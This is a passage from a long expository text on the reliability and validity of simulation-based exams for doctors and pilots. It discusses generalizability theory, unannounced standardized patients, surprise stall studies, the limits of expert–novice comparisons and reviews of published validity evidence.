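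The two raters' scores correlated at 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical management. The same doctors' scores in different emergencies correlated at only 0.21 for behaviour and 0.22 for technical management. Sinz and colleagues had expected behaviour to be more consistent across emergencies than technical skill, but it was not, and a doctor who communicated well in one emergency often communicated badly in the other.

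Researchers disagree about why doctors' scores on different cases correlate weakly. One explanation is that doctors know more about some conditions than others, but Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, found that a general problem-solving ability also contributes. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the weak correlation partly reflects imprecise measurement, since noisy scores would correlate weakly even if the underlying skill were stable.

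Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, challenge the idea that differences between cases are the main source of error. They analysed written exams from 6,342 graduating medical students, each with about 35 cases. About 80% of the error came from differences between questions within cases. If cases were the main source, a student would tend to do well or badly on all the questions about the same patient. They recommend two or three questions per case. It isn't clear that this holds for simulated emergencies, where a wrong diagnosis in the first minute can spoil everything that follows. Whether the error comes mainly from cases or from questions, the examiner needs many samples of performance.

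### Splitting up the variation in scores

Generalizability theory gives examiners a way to work out how many samples they need, and of what kind. In its simplest form, it divides the variance of scores (the square of their standard deviation) into four parts:

total variance = person + task + rater + residual

The person part of the variance in scores reflects differences between candidates that persist across tasks and raters, and is usually what the examiner wants to measure. The task part arises because some scenarios are harder than others, and the rater part because some raters are stricter. Everything else goes into the residual. If the data allow, analysts also separate out the interactions, especially the person-by-task interaction, which measures case specificity, the extent to which different people do well on different tasks.

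The table gives Sinz and colleagues' estimates for the behaviour scores. The rater row includes the interactions that involve raters.

| Share of variance | Anaesthetic reaction and malignant hyperthermia (10 doctors) | Anaesthetic reaction and bleeding (8 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Task | 0% | 44.8% |
| Person-by-task | 46.2% | 15.5% |
| Rater | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Residual | 17.6% | 12.6% |

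Estimates from so few doctors are rough, but a much larger dataset has a similar pattern. *Multiple tutorial-based assessments* covers 384 first-year students over eight course units. Consistent differences between students account for 10% of the variance, and changes in each student's performance from unit to unit account for 36%.

The variance components let an examiner predict the reliability of a test that nobody has run. If every candidate faces the same *t* tasks and the same *r* raters, then

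reliability = person ÷ (person + person-by-task/*t* + person-by-rater/*r* + residual/(*t* × *r*))

For the first pair of scenarios, these components are 1.10, 2.14, 0.42 and 0.81. Two scenarios and two raters therefore give a reliability of 1.10 ÷ (1.10 + 1.07 + 0.21 + 0.20), or 0.43. Adding raters without limit would raise this only to 0.51, whereas keeping two raters and using 20 scenarios would raise it to 0.76. If one rater marked everything, reliability could never exceed 0.72, however many scenarios were used, because that rater's partiality towards particular candidates would never average out. An OSCE reduces this problem by putting a different examiner at each station. Airlines also face disagreement between instructors about the same simulator session.

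The second pair does worse, reaching 0.56 with 20 scenarios. Sinz and colleagues conclude that a reliable exam would need more than 20, although they give the target reliability as 0.7 in one place and 0.8 in another.

The formula leaves out the task and rater parts because a hard scenario or a strict rater lowers everyone's score without changing the ranking. With a fixed pass mark, however, difficulty and strictness can affect who passes. In the second pair, doctors averaged 3.2 out of 9 on the anaesthetic reaction and 5.9 on the bleeding, so the choice of scenario could decide who passed. Counting differences in difficulty and strictness as error lowers reliability with two scenarios and two raters from 0.34 to 0.17. Sinz and colleagues suspect that the scenarios differed in difficulty partly because the manikin did not have realistic seizures.

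### How many stations are enough?

A shortcut called the Spearman–Brown formula needs only the reliability of a single station, *r*. For a test of *k* similar stations,

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Adding stations makes the total score more reliable because summing *k* stations multiplies the variance from consistent differences between people by *k*², but the variance from independent errors only by *k*. If one station has a reliability of 0.15, twelve stations have a reliability of 1.80 ÷ 2.65, or about 0.68, and twenty have a reliability of 3.00 ÷ 3.85, or about 0.78. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

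| Stations | Reliability | Chance that a candidate in the top half would be in the top half on a fresh set of stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 12 | 0.68 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 78% |

A test with one or two scenarios is only slightly better than chance at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 23 stations.

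The reliability of real exams varies around this example. *An objective structured clinical examination for the licentiate* describes a Canadian licensing exam with 40 stations across two forms, with reliabilities of only 0.56 and 0.60. If each form had 20 stations, a single station's reliability was below 0.1. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, eight surgical stations reached 0.7, and the analysts estimated that 14 would be enough to exceed 0.8. Both figures are uncertain because the exam had only 13 candidates. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, conclude that overall OSCE scores are often not very reliable and recommend using two examiners and many stations. Results are also mixed in dentistry, where *Assessment architecture, scoring,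 and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* reports Cronbach's alpha from about 0.61 to 0.86.

An exam can include more scenarios if each one is shorter. Sinz and colleagues cite a study of junior anaesthesia trainees that reached a reliability of 0.81 with seven 15-minute scenarios. Short scenarios are less realistic, however, because an emergency may not have time to develop as it would in an operating theatre. An exam board with one day per candidate therefore has to choose between a few long, detailed scenarios and many short ones, and using many short ones makes pass–fail decisions more reliable.

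One or two scenarios can be enough for other purposes, such as showing a doctor what to practise or measuring how a whole group performs, because individual errors average out over many people. But testing more people doesn't make up for using too few scenarios. Testing a thousand anaesthetists on a single emergency would give a precise estimate of how anaesthetists handle that emergency, but almost no information about how they would handle a different one.

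### A repeatable score for the wrong thing

Evidence for generalization can be strong even when the scoring rule rewards poor performance. Suppose a surgical simulator scores candidates only on how quickly they finish, and those who are fast on one task are fast on the others. Reliability across tasks would be high, and there would be no disagreement between raters because the software always gives the same recording the same score. But a candidate who tears an artery and finishes in four minutes would score higher than one who protects it and takes six.

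If a pass is supposed to mean that a surgeon can operate safely, the scoring inference fails when the exam scores speed, and better generalization makes matters worse. Suppose faster candidates tend to be slightly less safe, with a true correlation of −0.3 between speed and safety. Scores on a one-station test with a reliability of 0.15 would correlate with safety at −0.3 × √0.15, or about −0.12. With twenty stations, the correlation would be about −0.26, so the longer exam would favor less safe surgeons more strongly.

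Reliability statistics can't reveal this problem, because they only compare the test's scores with one another. Finding it requires checking what earns the marks, for example by having surgeons watch the highest-scoring recordings without knowing the scores and say which candidates they would trust with a patient. A penalty for damage might help, but if it is small, a fast candidate can still earn back the lost marks. A safer rule is to fail anyone who makes a critical error, however quickly they finish.

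## How people behave when they know a scenario is simulated

Fair scoring and plenty of stations don't help if candidates behave differently in the exam than they do at work. Response-process evidence addresses this problem by examining what examinees and raters think and do. Cook and Hatala also count rater training, video quality and protection against cheating as evidence of this kind. For example, a trainee who has heard from an earlier candidate that the next patient is bleeding internally can call for blood within seconds, and the examiner will give credit for a diagnosis the trainee never made.

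Honest candidates can also get misleading scores. They may try harder because someone is watching, which usually raises their scores above their everyday standard, although nerves can lower them. They may also do things the patient doesn't need in the hope of earning marks. This raises a checklist score without improving the care, though an expert giving a global rating may notice and give a lower one.

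Candidates also lack the fear, surprise and stakes of the real event. A pilot who expects an engine to fail has already partly decided what to do, so the lack of surprise raises scores. The lack of fear also raises them if fear would have impaired the pilot. Low stakes can raise or lower scores, because a doctor may think more clearly when nobody can die, or may not bother to double-check a dose. Participants in a human uplift study may likewise give up sooner than a determined attacker would.

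### What doctors can do and what they do

Medical educators distinguish competence, what a doctor can do when tested, from performance, what the doctor does in daily practice. Licensing exams measure competence, and licensing bodies assume it predicts performance. *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) tested this assumption by putting the same doctors through the same cases twice, once without their knowledge.

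Researchers invited all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg to accept visits from standardized patients, actors trained to present a case the same way each time. The 137 who agreed knew that actors might come during the next three years, but not when or with what complaint. At least a year later, actors visited 39 practices during normal surgery hours. They came with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea or a painful shoulder, or for a diabetes check-up, and afterwards recorded what the doctor had done.

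The researchers had asked the doctors to report any patient they suspected of being an actor. The doctors detected none across 156 visits and could not recall the actors later, so recognizing an actor can't explain how they behaved. But knowing that any patient might be an actor could have made them a little more careful, in which case they ordinarily performed worse than the study suggests.

Five months after the visits, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in rooms equipped like their own. The researchers told them to do their best, without time pressure, and said that quality would count, not quantity. National guidelines defined some actions as obligatory, such as asking a headache patient where the pain was, and others as intermediate, such as measuring blood pressure. The researchers counted everything else as superfluous.

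| Average total for the four cases | In practice | In the exam | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 | 32% |
| Intermediate actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 | 46% |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 | 123% |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 | 50% |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 | 44% |

The doctors could clearly do more than they usually did, but of the 27 extra actions in the exam, 12 were obligatory and 11 were superfluous. The exam also gave them unlimited time, and per minute they carried out slightly fewer obligatory actions in the exam (0.88) than in practice (0.96). Some of the difference therefore probably came from the extra time and would have appeared even if nobody had been watching.

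For *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent actors with symptoms of a urinary tract infection to 48 general practitioners, who could not tell them from real patients. Two months later, the same doctors worked through a written simulation. Overall scores were similar, but a closer analysis showed that the doctors did better with the actors and chose more unnecessary actions on paper. They may have chosen the extra actions to impress an examiner, but an equally plausible explanation is that ordering a test on paper takes no time and causes no patient any discomfort.

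OSCE candidates have a stronger incentive to pad than these doctors did, because checklists give marks for thoroughness. A student who expects a checklist may ask a rapid series of closed questions about allergies, smoking and family history before the patient has finished describing the pain. Examiners could test this by telling half the candidates to expect a checklist and half to expect a global rating, then comparing recordings of the two groups. More of this questioning in the checklist group would mean that the scores partly reflected exam technique.

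In research with unannounced patients, the actors' reports may be unreliable because the actors must remember a whole consultation. Rethans and colleagues compared the actors' reports with those of a panel of doctors and found agreement between 0.8 and 1.0, where 1.0 is perfect. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, had actors secretly record their visits so that a trained reviewer could score the tapes independently.

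### Does the exam at least predict practice?

Rethans and colleagues expected doctors to do more in the exam, but they also expected those who did well there to do well in practice. The correlation between the two total scores was −0.04, and for obligatory actions alone it was 0.00. With 34 doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the total-score correlation is roughly −0.37 to 0.30, so a modest positive relationship is possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

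The researchers then calculated an efficiency score, the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory, and divided it by consultation length. With this measure, the correlation rose to 0.45, or 0.77 without the diabetes case. They concluded that competence does predict performance once an exam accounts for efficiency and time.

That conclusion is too generous, because efficiency alone correlated at only 0.08 between exam and practice, while consultation length alone correlated at 0.49. The combined measure seems to work mainly because doctors who have longer consultations in the exam also have longer ones in practice. A licensing body would learn something about a doctor's pace from the combined score, but little about whether the doctor asks the right questions.

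Low scores in practice don't necessarily mean poor care. In the diabetes case, doctors carried out only 34% of the obligatory actions when the actor came to their surgery. They explained that they would normally spread these actions over several visits, because diabetes is a chronic disease. The actors were also highly satisfied with nearly all the consultations. An assessor who only counts actions can't tell whether a doctor skipped an item out of carelessness or because they knew it could wait.

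The study is unusually good evidence about extrapolation because it kept the cases the same and changed mainly whether the doctors knew they were being tested. However, it used only four cases, and only 31% of the invited doctors volunteered.

### Emergencies that pilots don't expect

Researchers can send an actor posing as a patient to a doctor unannounced, but they cannot safely create a real emergency in flight to see how a crew reacts. Aviation researchers instead include an emergency in a simulator session without telling the pilots in advance, so the pilots know that they are in a simulator but not what is about to happen.

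In 2013 Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a study of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. In a high-fidelity simulator, the pilots faced abnormal events such as stalls, wind shear and engine failure, first as they had practiced them in training and then in unfamiliar forms. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly to the familiar versions but often struggled or made critical errors with the unfamiliar ones.

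A familiar drill tests whether a pilot can carry out a procedure once the emergency is obvious. Geven argued that pilots must also learn, as a separate skill, to recognise an emergency in its many possible forms. Standard training and recurrent checks that rely on familiar events can therefore omit part of the construct. However, an unfamiliar version of an emergency may be harder than a familiar one even when the pilot expects it, so Geven's study can't isolate the effect of surprise.

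Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, came closer to isolating it by using the same event both times. They also point out that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. Their event was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot must push the nose down to recover. After a briefing, 20 male airline pilots practised recovering from eight stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator.

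Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice, once expecting it and once not, in an order that varied between pilots. Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot it would happen when the aircraft crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected one, they falsely told him that stall practice was over and that he would now judge illusions of spatial disorientation. The stall began while he was looking away from the instruments to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the simulator adjusted the controls without the pilot's knowledge to raise the nose.

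The researchers scored four parts of the recovery procedure recommended by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who met it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin the recovery by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
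| Use the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised, and none met more. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unexpected stall and 1.4 in the expected one, so the cover story had worked. The researchers combined surprise with looking away, so some of the drop may have come from looking away. The consequences were also milder than the table suggests, since every pilot recovered and none came near a critical safety limit.

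Landman and colleagues created surprise but apparently not much additional fear. Anxiety ratings rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which was not statistically significant. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues) describes how stress after a startling event persists or grows if the person judges the threat to be real. Pilots in a simulator always have good reason to judge that it isn't, so even a well-hidden emergency may make them look better than they would in the air.

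Landman (2023) used a surprise stall in a test comparing two kinds of training. One group of pilots had trained by bringing on stalls themselves and feeling them develop, while the other had started from paused situations and had to recover as soon as the simulator resumed. In the surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but reported more time pressure.

An exam can't easily be both highly reliable and full of surprises. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) cites the FAA's definition of unexpected events as those that surprise pilots by violating their expectations. A reliable score requires many scenarios, but after one or two hidden failures in a session, a pilot will expect another.

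### Ways to find out what examinees are doing

In a think-aloud protocol, examinees say what they are thinking as they work. This can reveal that a trainee reached the right diagnosis by guessing, or recognised a scenario from a textbook. But talking takes attention, and may slow people down or make them more methodical than usual. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the commentary afterwards, while replaying a recording, but people may then give reasons they didn't have at the time.

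Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. A pilot may respond late because he hasn't yet looked at the instruments or because he has looked and not understood them. Eye tracking could have helped Landman and colleagues separate distraction from surprise by showing whether the pilot had looked, though not how he interpreted the reading.

Physiological measures can help check whether a scenario produced the intended state. Landman and colleagues recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Skin conductance rose more in the surprise stall, but heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls. If they had measured only heart rate, they might have concluded that the two stalls affected the pilots equally. Both measures respond to mental effort as well as stress, so neither can show that someone was afraid.

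Many simulators log every action. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) used one to study how emergency physicians at hospitals without a specialist trauma centre decide which injured patients to transfer to such a centre. In the online simulation, 45 physicians treated several patients at once, while the conditions of untreated patients worsened. They ordered diagnostic tests in 82% of cases, consulted specialists in 22%, and spent an average of 2.6 minutes on each case. They were evidently working through the cases rather than clicking at random, though the log doesn't record their reasons.

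Debriefing can reveal some of the reasons for participants' behavior. More than half of the physicians who completed a questionnaire said the simulation had frustrated them, and interviews with 12 participants suggested two different causes. Some described the pressure of several patients needing attention at once, which belongs in a test of emergency medicine. Others had struggled with the controls, and one described "learning how to play the game while trying to make decisions". Difficulty with the controls is a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and the log would not have distinguished it from the pressure of treating several patients.

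Almost all of those interviewed thought the simulation was realistic, but this was a poor indicator of whether they behaved in it as they did at work.

### When the ranking is enough

Defenders of simulated tests can reply that behaviour in the test need not match behaviour at work, provided the test still puts people in the right order. An air force choosing the best tenth of its applicants doesn't care if they all tried unusually hard. The reply is sound if everyone gains about the same amount from being tested:

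exam score = score in practice + boost

The boost doctors get in an exam can change their ranking only if it varies between them. If those who do least in practice gain the most, the exam ranking may not reflect the ranking in practice at all. The averages, spreads and correlation reported by Rethans and colleagues imply that the boost averaged 27 actions with a standard deviation of about 15, so roughly two-thirds of the doctors would have gained between 12 and 42 actions. Some of this variation is measurement error, but there is far too much of it to treat the boost as constant.

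In Landman and colleagues' study, five pilots met three fewer of the four criteria when a stall surprised them than when they were warned of it. Each must have met at least three when warned and at most one when surprised. The average pilot met 2.3 and 1.0 respectively, so these five were above average in the expected stall and no better than average in the unexpected one. Pilots had only one attempt in each condition, so some of this could be chance, but the expected stall seems an unsafe basis for choosing pilots who will cope with a surprise.

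A test can't rank people if they all get the same result. Casner's 18 pilots all responded correctly to the familiar emergencies and differed only on the unfamiliar versions. A predictable exam can therefore leave out the information an examiner needs most.

Mohan and colleagues could check the ranking directly because they had records of real patients treated by 38 of their physicians. In the simulation, physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. In practice, they typically transferred two of the nine severely injured patients they saw each year and 15 of the 579 with minor injuries. Part of the gap is probably reasonable, because half of the simulated trauma cases were severe, compared with fewer than 2% in practice, and a simulated transfer required much less work.

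The researchers distinguished between physicians' ability to tell severe injuries from minor ones and their general willingness to transfer a patient when in doubt, both of which affect these decisions. Across the whole group, diagnostic ability in the simulation did not correlate with diagnostic ability in practice. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46, but its confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.76. The correlation for willingness to transfer was 0.22, with an interval that included zero. The simulation might therefore help rank experienced physicians by diagnostic skill, but there is no good evidence that it can identify those who are too reluctant to transfer. Physicians' decisions within the simulation were consistent, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80, so unreliable simulator scores are unlikely to be the main reason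 for the weak correlations.

An exam that raised every score equally would rank doctors correctly, but it could still badly mislead a licensing body about how they practise if the decision depended on a fixed standard. Suppose the body required Rethans's doctors to carry out 60% of the obligatory actions. If scores follow a bell curve, about 94% would pass in the exam, but only about 28% would reach that standard in their own surgeries.

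When most people perform better in an exam than at work, a fail is stronger evidence of how someone usually practises than a pass is. A doctor who can't examine a shoulder properly with unlimited time and an examiner watching probably doesn't do it properly on a busy afternoon, but one who can may still not bother when busy. This holds only if the candidate failed for a relevant reason. Someone who failed because the simulator's controls were confusing may be good with patients.

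## Expert–novice differences and the quality of published validity evidence

The direct way to find out whether a simulator exam ranks doctors correctly is to compare their scores with how they treat patients, as Rethans, Mohan and their colleagues did. Most researchers do something easier. They give the test to experienced and inexperienced people and check that the experienced ones score higher. This is an expert–novice comparison, and it rests on a short argument:

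1. Experts have more of the skill than novices.
2. Experts score higher on the test.
3. Therefore, the test measures the skill.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Senior surgeons operate better than third-year medical students and also have more grey hair, but nobody would assess a surgeon by hair colour. The example comes from the education researcher Geoff Norman, whom Cook, Zendejas and colleagues (2013) cite in *What counts as validity evidence?*

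David Cook, the first author of that review, set out the objection at length in *Much ado about differences* (2015). He calls the problem confounding, meaning that several explanations fit the same difference in scores. Cook and Hatala illustrate it with an imaginary suturing test that in fact measures sterile technique and ignores the stitches. Senior doctors would almost certainly score higher on this test than medical students, because they are better at sterile technique. Since they are also better at suturing, researchers might well conclude from the scores that the test was a good measure of suturing.

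Researchers who conclude from experts' higher scores that a test measures the intended skill are assuming that nothing else separating experts from novices could have raised those scores. That assumption is hard to defend when the groups are senior surgeons and students. The surgeons have handled the instruments before, know the vocabulary in the instructions, and may be calmer with someone watching. Some of the students will also leave surgery before they become experts, so the groups may have differed from the start.

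Researchers can make the premise more plausible by choosing groups that differ in fewer ways. A theatre nurse who hands instruments to the surgeon is expert in sterile technique but may rarely stitch. If surgeons outscored such nurses on the suturing test, sterile technique would be a much less likely explanation. Researchers can also compare people at the same general level of training, only some of whom have been trained in the task. Cook and colleagues found 33 studies that did this and 147 that compared general levels of training. The narrower comparison removes differences in age and general experience, although people who trained on the simulator may simply have learned how the simulator works.

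### A correlation that ranks nobody

Even a test that measures the right skill in this broad sense may not help a hospital decide which of its trainees are ready. The hospital already knows that its surgeons are better than its students, and an average difference between the two groups doesn't show whether a particular trainee is ready.

Suppose researchers give a suturing test to equal numbers of students and surgeons, and also have a perfect measure of real suturing skill. The students average 50 points on both measures and the surgeons average 70. Both measures have a standard deviation of 10 within each group, so the surgeons are ahead by two standard deviations. But within each group the two measures are unrelated, so a student with a high test score is no more likely than any other student to suture well.

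The correlation across everyone is the covariance of the two measures (the average product of people's distances from the two overall averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations. The overall average is 60. The student group is 10 points below it on both measures and the surgeon group 10 points above it on both, which contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the covariance. Individual differences within the groups contribute nothing. The variance of each measure is 100 from the gap between groups plus 100 from the spread within them. Therefore

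*r* = 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.50

More generally, if the groups are equal in size, the gap on both measures is *d* within-group standard deviations, and the correlation within each group is *w*, then

*r* = (*w* + *d*²/4) ÷ (1 + *d*²/4)

The table shows what happens when *w* is zero and scores follow a bell curve.

| Gap between experts and novices (*d*) | Pooled correlation between test and skill | Chance that a random expert outscores a random novice | Chance that the higher scorer of two novices is the more skilled |
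|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 92% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 99.8% | 50% |

A hospital that applied the pooled correlation of 0.50 to its trainees would expect someone at the 84th percentile on the test to be at about the 69th percentile in real skill. The correct prediction is the 50th percentile, so choosing trainees by score would work no better than choosing them at random.

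The pooled figure can even be positive when the test ranks trainees backwards. In the earlier example of an exam that scored only speed, faster candidates tended to be slightly less safe, with a correlation of −0.3. If experts were two standard deviations both faster and safer than novices, the correlation between speed and safety across both groups would be (−0.3 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.35. Researchers who reported only this figure would appear to show that the exam rewards safety.

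Mixing the groups also inflates reliability, as it probably did for Xie and colleagues' lumbar puncture test. Cook calls estimating reliability from an expert–novice sample a serious conceptual flaw. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (2026) describes a test of repairing a broken wrist on which novices and experienced surgeons differed by 4.2 standard deviations, with every novice at or below the cut score and every experienced surgeon at or above it. Cronbach's alpha was 0.79, which the researchers call acceptable. But with groups of equal size and a gap that large spread evenly over the items, alpha would be about 0.82 even if the items were completely unrelated within each group. If the researchers calculated alpha over both groups together, 0.79 is weak evidence that the scores can separate one novice from another.

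A gap this large could still be useful to a training programme that only needs to know whether a novice has reached the level of experienced surgeons, not how novices compare with one another. But each participant performed just one procedure, so a novice who reached that level might not do so on another fracture. The programme would also need evidence that the marks come from skills that matter when operating on a real wrist.

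The same caution applies to some of the most encouraging results for FLS, the keyhole-surgery exam. *Validity evidence for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) program* (Zendejas, Ruparel and Cook, 2015) reports correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 between FLS scores and ratings of the same people removing gallbladders. Both underlying studies mixed residents with practising surgeons. Pooling the groups could produce a correlation of 0.8 by itself only if their averages were four standard deviations apart on both measures, so scores and ratings are probably also related among people at the same stage. That correlation is probably lower than 0.8, and it is the one a programme director needs when choosing among residents in the same year.

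Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the correlation separately for each level of training. Better still, as Cook recommends, they can recruit people like those who will take the exam and compare their scores with an independent measure of the same skill, taken at the same time or later. He points out that few tests are meant for both first-year and final-year students. Comparing such different groups can inflate results, as it has in medical research. Studies that evaluated diagnostic tests by comparing patients already known to be ill with a separate group of healthy people overestimated accuracy about threefold, because they left out the hard cases in between.

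### When experts don't score higher

Cook wants researchers to keep using expert–novice comparisons, but he argues that they are most interesting when the expected difference doesn't appear. If experts do have more of a skill but don't score higher on a test of it, the test is probably flawed.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the absence of an expert–novice difference is more informative than its presence. Suppose half of all new simulator tests measure the intended skill, and these tests show a difference 95% of the time. The other half show one 80% of the time, because experts outperform novices at almost any hospital task. If a difference appears, the probability that a test measures the intended skill rises only from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If no difference appears, the probability falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

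Blanié, Amorim and colleagues (2020) reported a result of the second kind in *Assessing validity evidence for a serious game dedicated to patient clinical deterioration*. Their computer game presents nurses with three patients who are slowly getting worse, one bleeding after a hip replacement, one with a head injury and one with a blocked intestine. The player takes a history, examines the patient, and decides when to call a doctor and what to say. Clinical and teaching experts wrote the cases to fit the French nursing curriculum, and the team tested them before the study. Intensive care nurses rated the content at about 8 out of 10.

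The researchers expected students to score about 60 out of 100 and expert nurses about 80, and calculated that 12 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. They recruited 25 students, 25 recent graduates and 21 experts. The experts rated their own experience of bleeding after surgery at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 2.1 for the students. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in score or playing time. The game's expert authorship, good fit with the curriculum and high ratings for realism had not revealed this problem. Blanié and colleagues concluded that the game could be used for teaching but not for exams that count.

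Finding no difference between experts and novices is informative only if the study is large enough to detect one and the experts are better at what is being assessed. Cook and colleagues quote a study by LeBlanc and others in which residents outscored medical students on technical skill and on how coherently they spoke to patients, but not on empathy or on verbal and nonverbal communication. LeBlanc's team considered that the exam format or the raters might be unable to detect differences in communication. They concluded that residents most likely do not communicate better than final-year students in general, because earlier research suggested that empathy is a fairly stable trait.

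When expert and novice scores don't differ, researchers may be right to conclude that they have learned something about residents. But if they would also have treated a difference as support for the test, no result of the comparison can count against it. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand which scores should differ, by roughly how much, and what they will conclude if they don't. They can also name some scores that should not differ. Cook suggests professionalism as an attribute that need not rise with training, so a large gap in professionalism scores would be as suspicious as no gap in suturing scores.

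Used this way, the comparison is a reasonable screening test. It is cheap and quick, and a few dozen people are enough. A team designing a simulator could try out ten tasks in a month and discard those on which surgeons do no better than students, before paying for a study that follows trainees for years as they treat patients. The predecessor of FLS, for example, had tasks in which candidates applied clips and placed a mesh, but scores on them were not significantly related to level of training or to skill in operations on pigs. The developers left both tasks out of FLS.

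The exam has kept the task of tying off tissue with a loop, on which several studies have found no difference between levels of experience. Zendejas and colleagues note that it is also the exam's most expensive task, and suggest dropping it unless someone shows that it tests a critical skill. Confirming a patient's identity, for example, belongs in a lumbar puncture checklist even if every student remembers to do it, because a doctor who forgets may harm someone. A pass–fail exam could likewise have reason to keep the loop task if it tests an essential skill that nearly everyone has. Nobody seems to have presented evidence that it does, and Falco and colleagues still listed the task as part of the exam in 2025.

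### What researchers have published

Most researchers use expert–novice comparisons to support a test's validity rather than to screen out poor tests. In 2013 Cook, Hatala and three colleagues reviewed 417 studies that evaluated simulator-based tests of health professionals. Of these, 306 (73%) compared experts with novices, and 138 of those reported no other evidence of validity. Only 128 studies (31%) related scores to a separate measure, while 39% reported evidence about reliability and 34% reported evidence about content.

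A third of the 417 studies relied entirely on expert–novice comparisons for validity evidence. Another 19 reported none, even though their stated aim was to evaluate a test.

Cook and colleagues then looked more closely at the 217 studies that had at least two of Messick's five kinds of evidence. This selection favours the better studies, so the percentages below are higher than they would be for the whole field.

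| What the researchers did | Studies (of 217) |
|---|---|
| Compared scores between levels of training or other groups of trainees | 168 (77%) |
| Checked agreement between raters | 117 (54%) |
| Compared scores with another measure from the same simulator | 60 (28%) |
| Checked consistency between stations or tasks | 40 (18%) |
| Compared scores with care of real patients within a month | 11 (5%) |
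| Compared scores with care of real patients a month or more later | 6 (3%) |
| Examined an expected effect of the test on trainees or patients | 2 (1%) |
| Asked raters to think aloud while scoring | 0 |

The separate measure used in 31% of studies was often not very independent of the score it was compared with. In the closer review, 102 studies had a separate measure, and the most common kind was another number from the same simulator. A candidate's time and path length might correlate well because both depend on familiarity with the handles. At most 17 of the 217 studies compared scores with patient care, which is what a hospital most needs to know about.

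Researchers also seldom connected scores to decisions. They named what they meant to measure, such as teamwork or skill at keyhole surgery, in 86% of the 217 studies. They stated beforehand how anyone might use the scores to make a decision in only 5%, and discussed it after seeing the results in only 19%. None of the studies used Kane's framework.

These reviews covered physical models, manikins and virtual reality, but not exams that rely only on actors. They counted kinds of evidence without judging how strong or how favourable each piece was, so a study with one excellent comparison between scores and patient outcomes would count for less than a study with three weak kinds of evidence. This could make the field look weaker than it is, but not by much, because so few studies involved patients.

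Validity evidence for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) exam should be relatively strong, since many teams have studied it and a surgeon's career can depend on it. Zendejas and colleagues found 23 studies with 1,280 participants. Total scores rose with level of training in 17 of them. Fifteen studies offered only one kind of evidence, and just one of the 23 measured agreement between raters. The choice of tasks was based on a consensus among five expert surgeons, but the published account didn't explain how they reached it. No study had examined whether the exam, or the extra training for people who failed it, benefited patients or trainees.

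Zendejas and colleagues ask researchers to stop using expert–novice comparisons to justify the FLS exam. They don't call its scores invalid or recommend abandoning it. Their request is fair, because examiners would learn almost nothing new from an eighteenth study showing that surgeons outscore students.

Cook and Hatala also report important gaps in the evidence for OSATS. By early 2013, nobody had published evidence linking scores from a multi-station OSATS exam to performance with real patients, or evidence about the decisions programmes base on those scores. The available studies better supported using OSATS to show trainees what to practise, a use in which a wrong score does little harm.

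### Has practice improved?

In *Gathering Validity Evidence for Surgical Simulation*, Borgersen, Naur and colleagues (2018) found 498 studies of simulator-based surgical tests from January 2008 to July 2017, with 18,312 participants in all. The number rose from about 30 a year at the start of the period to between 70 and 90 near the end.

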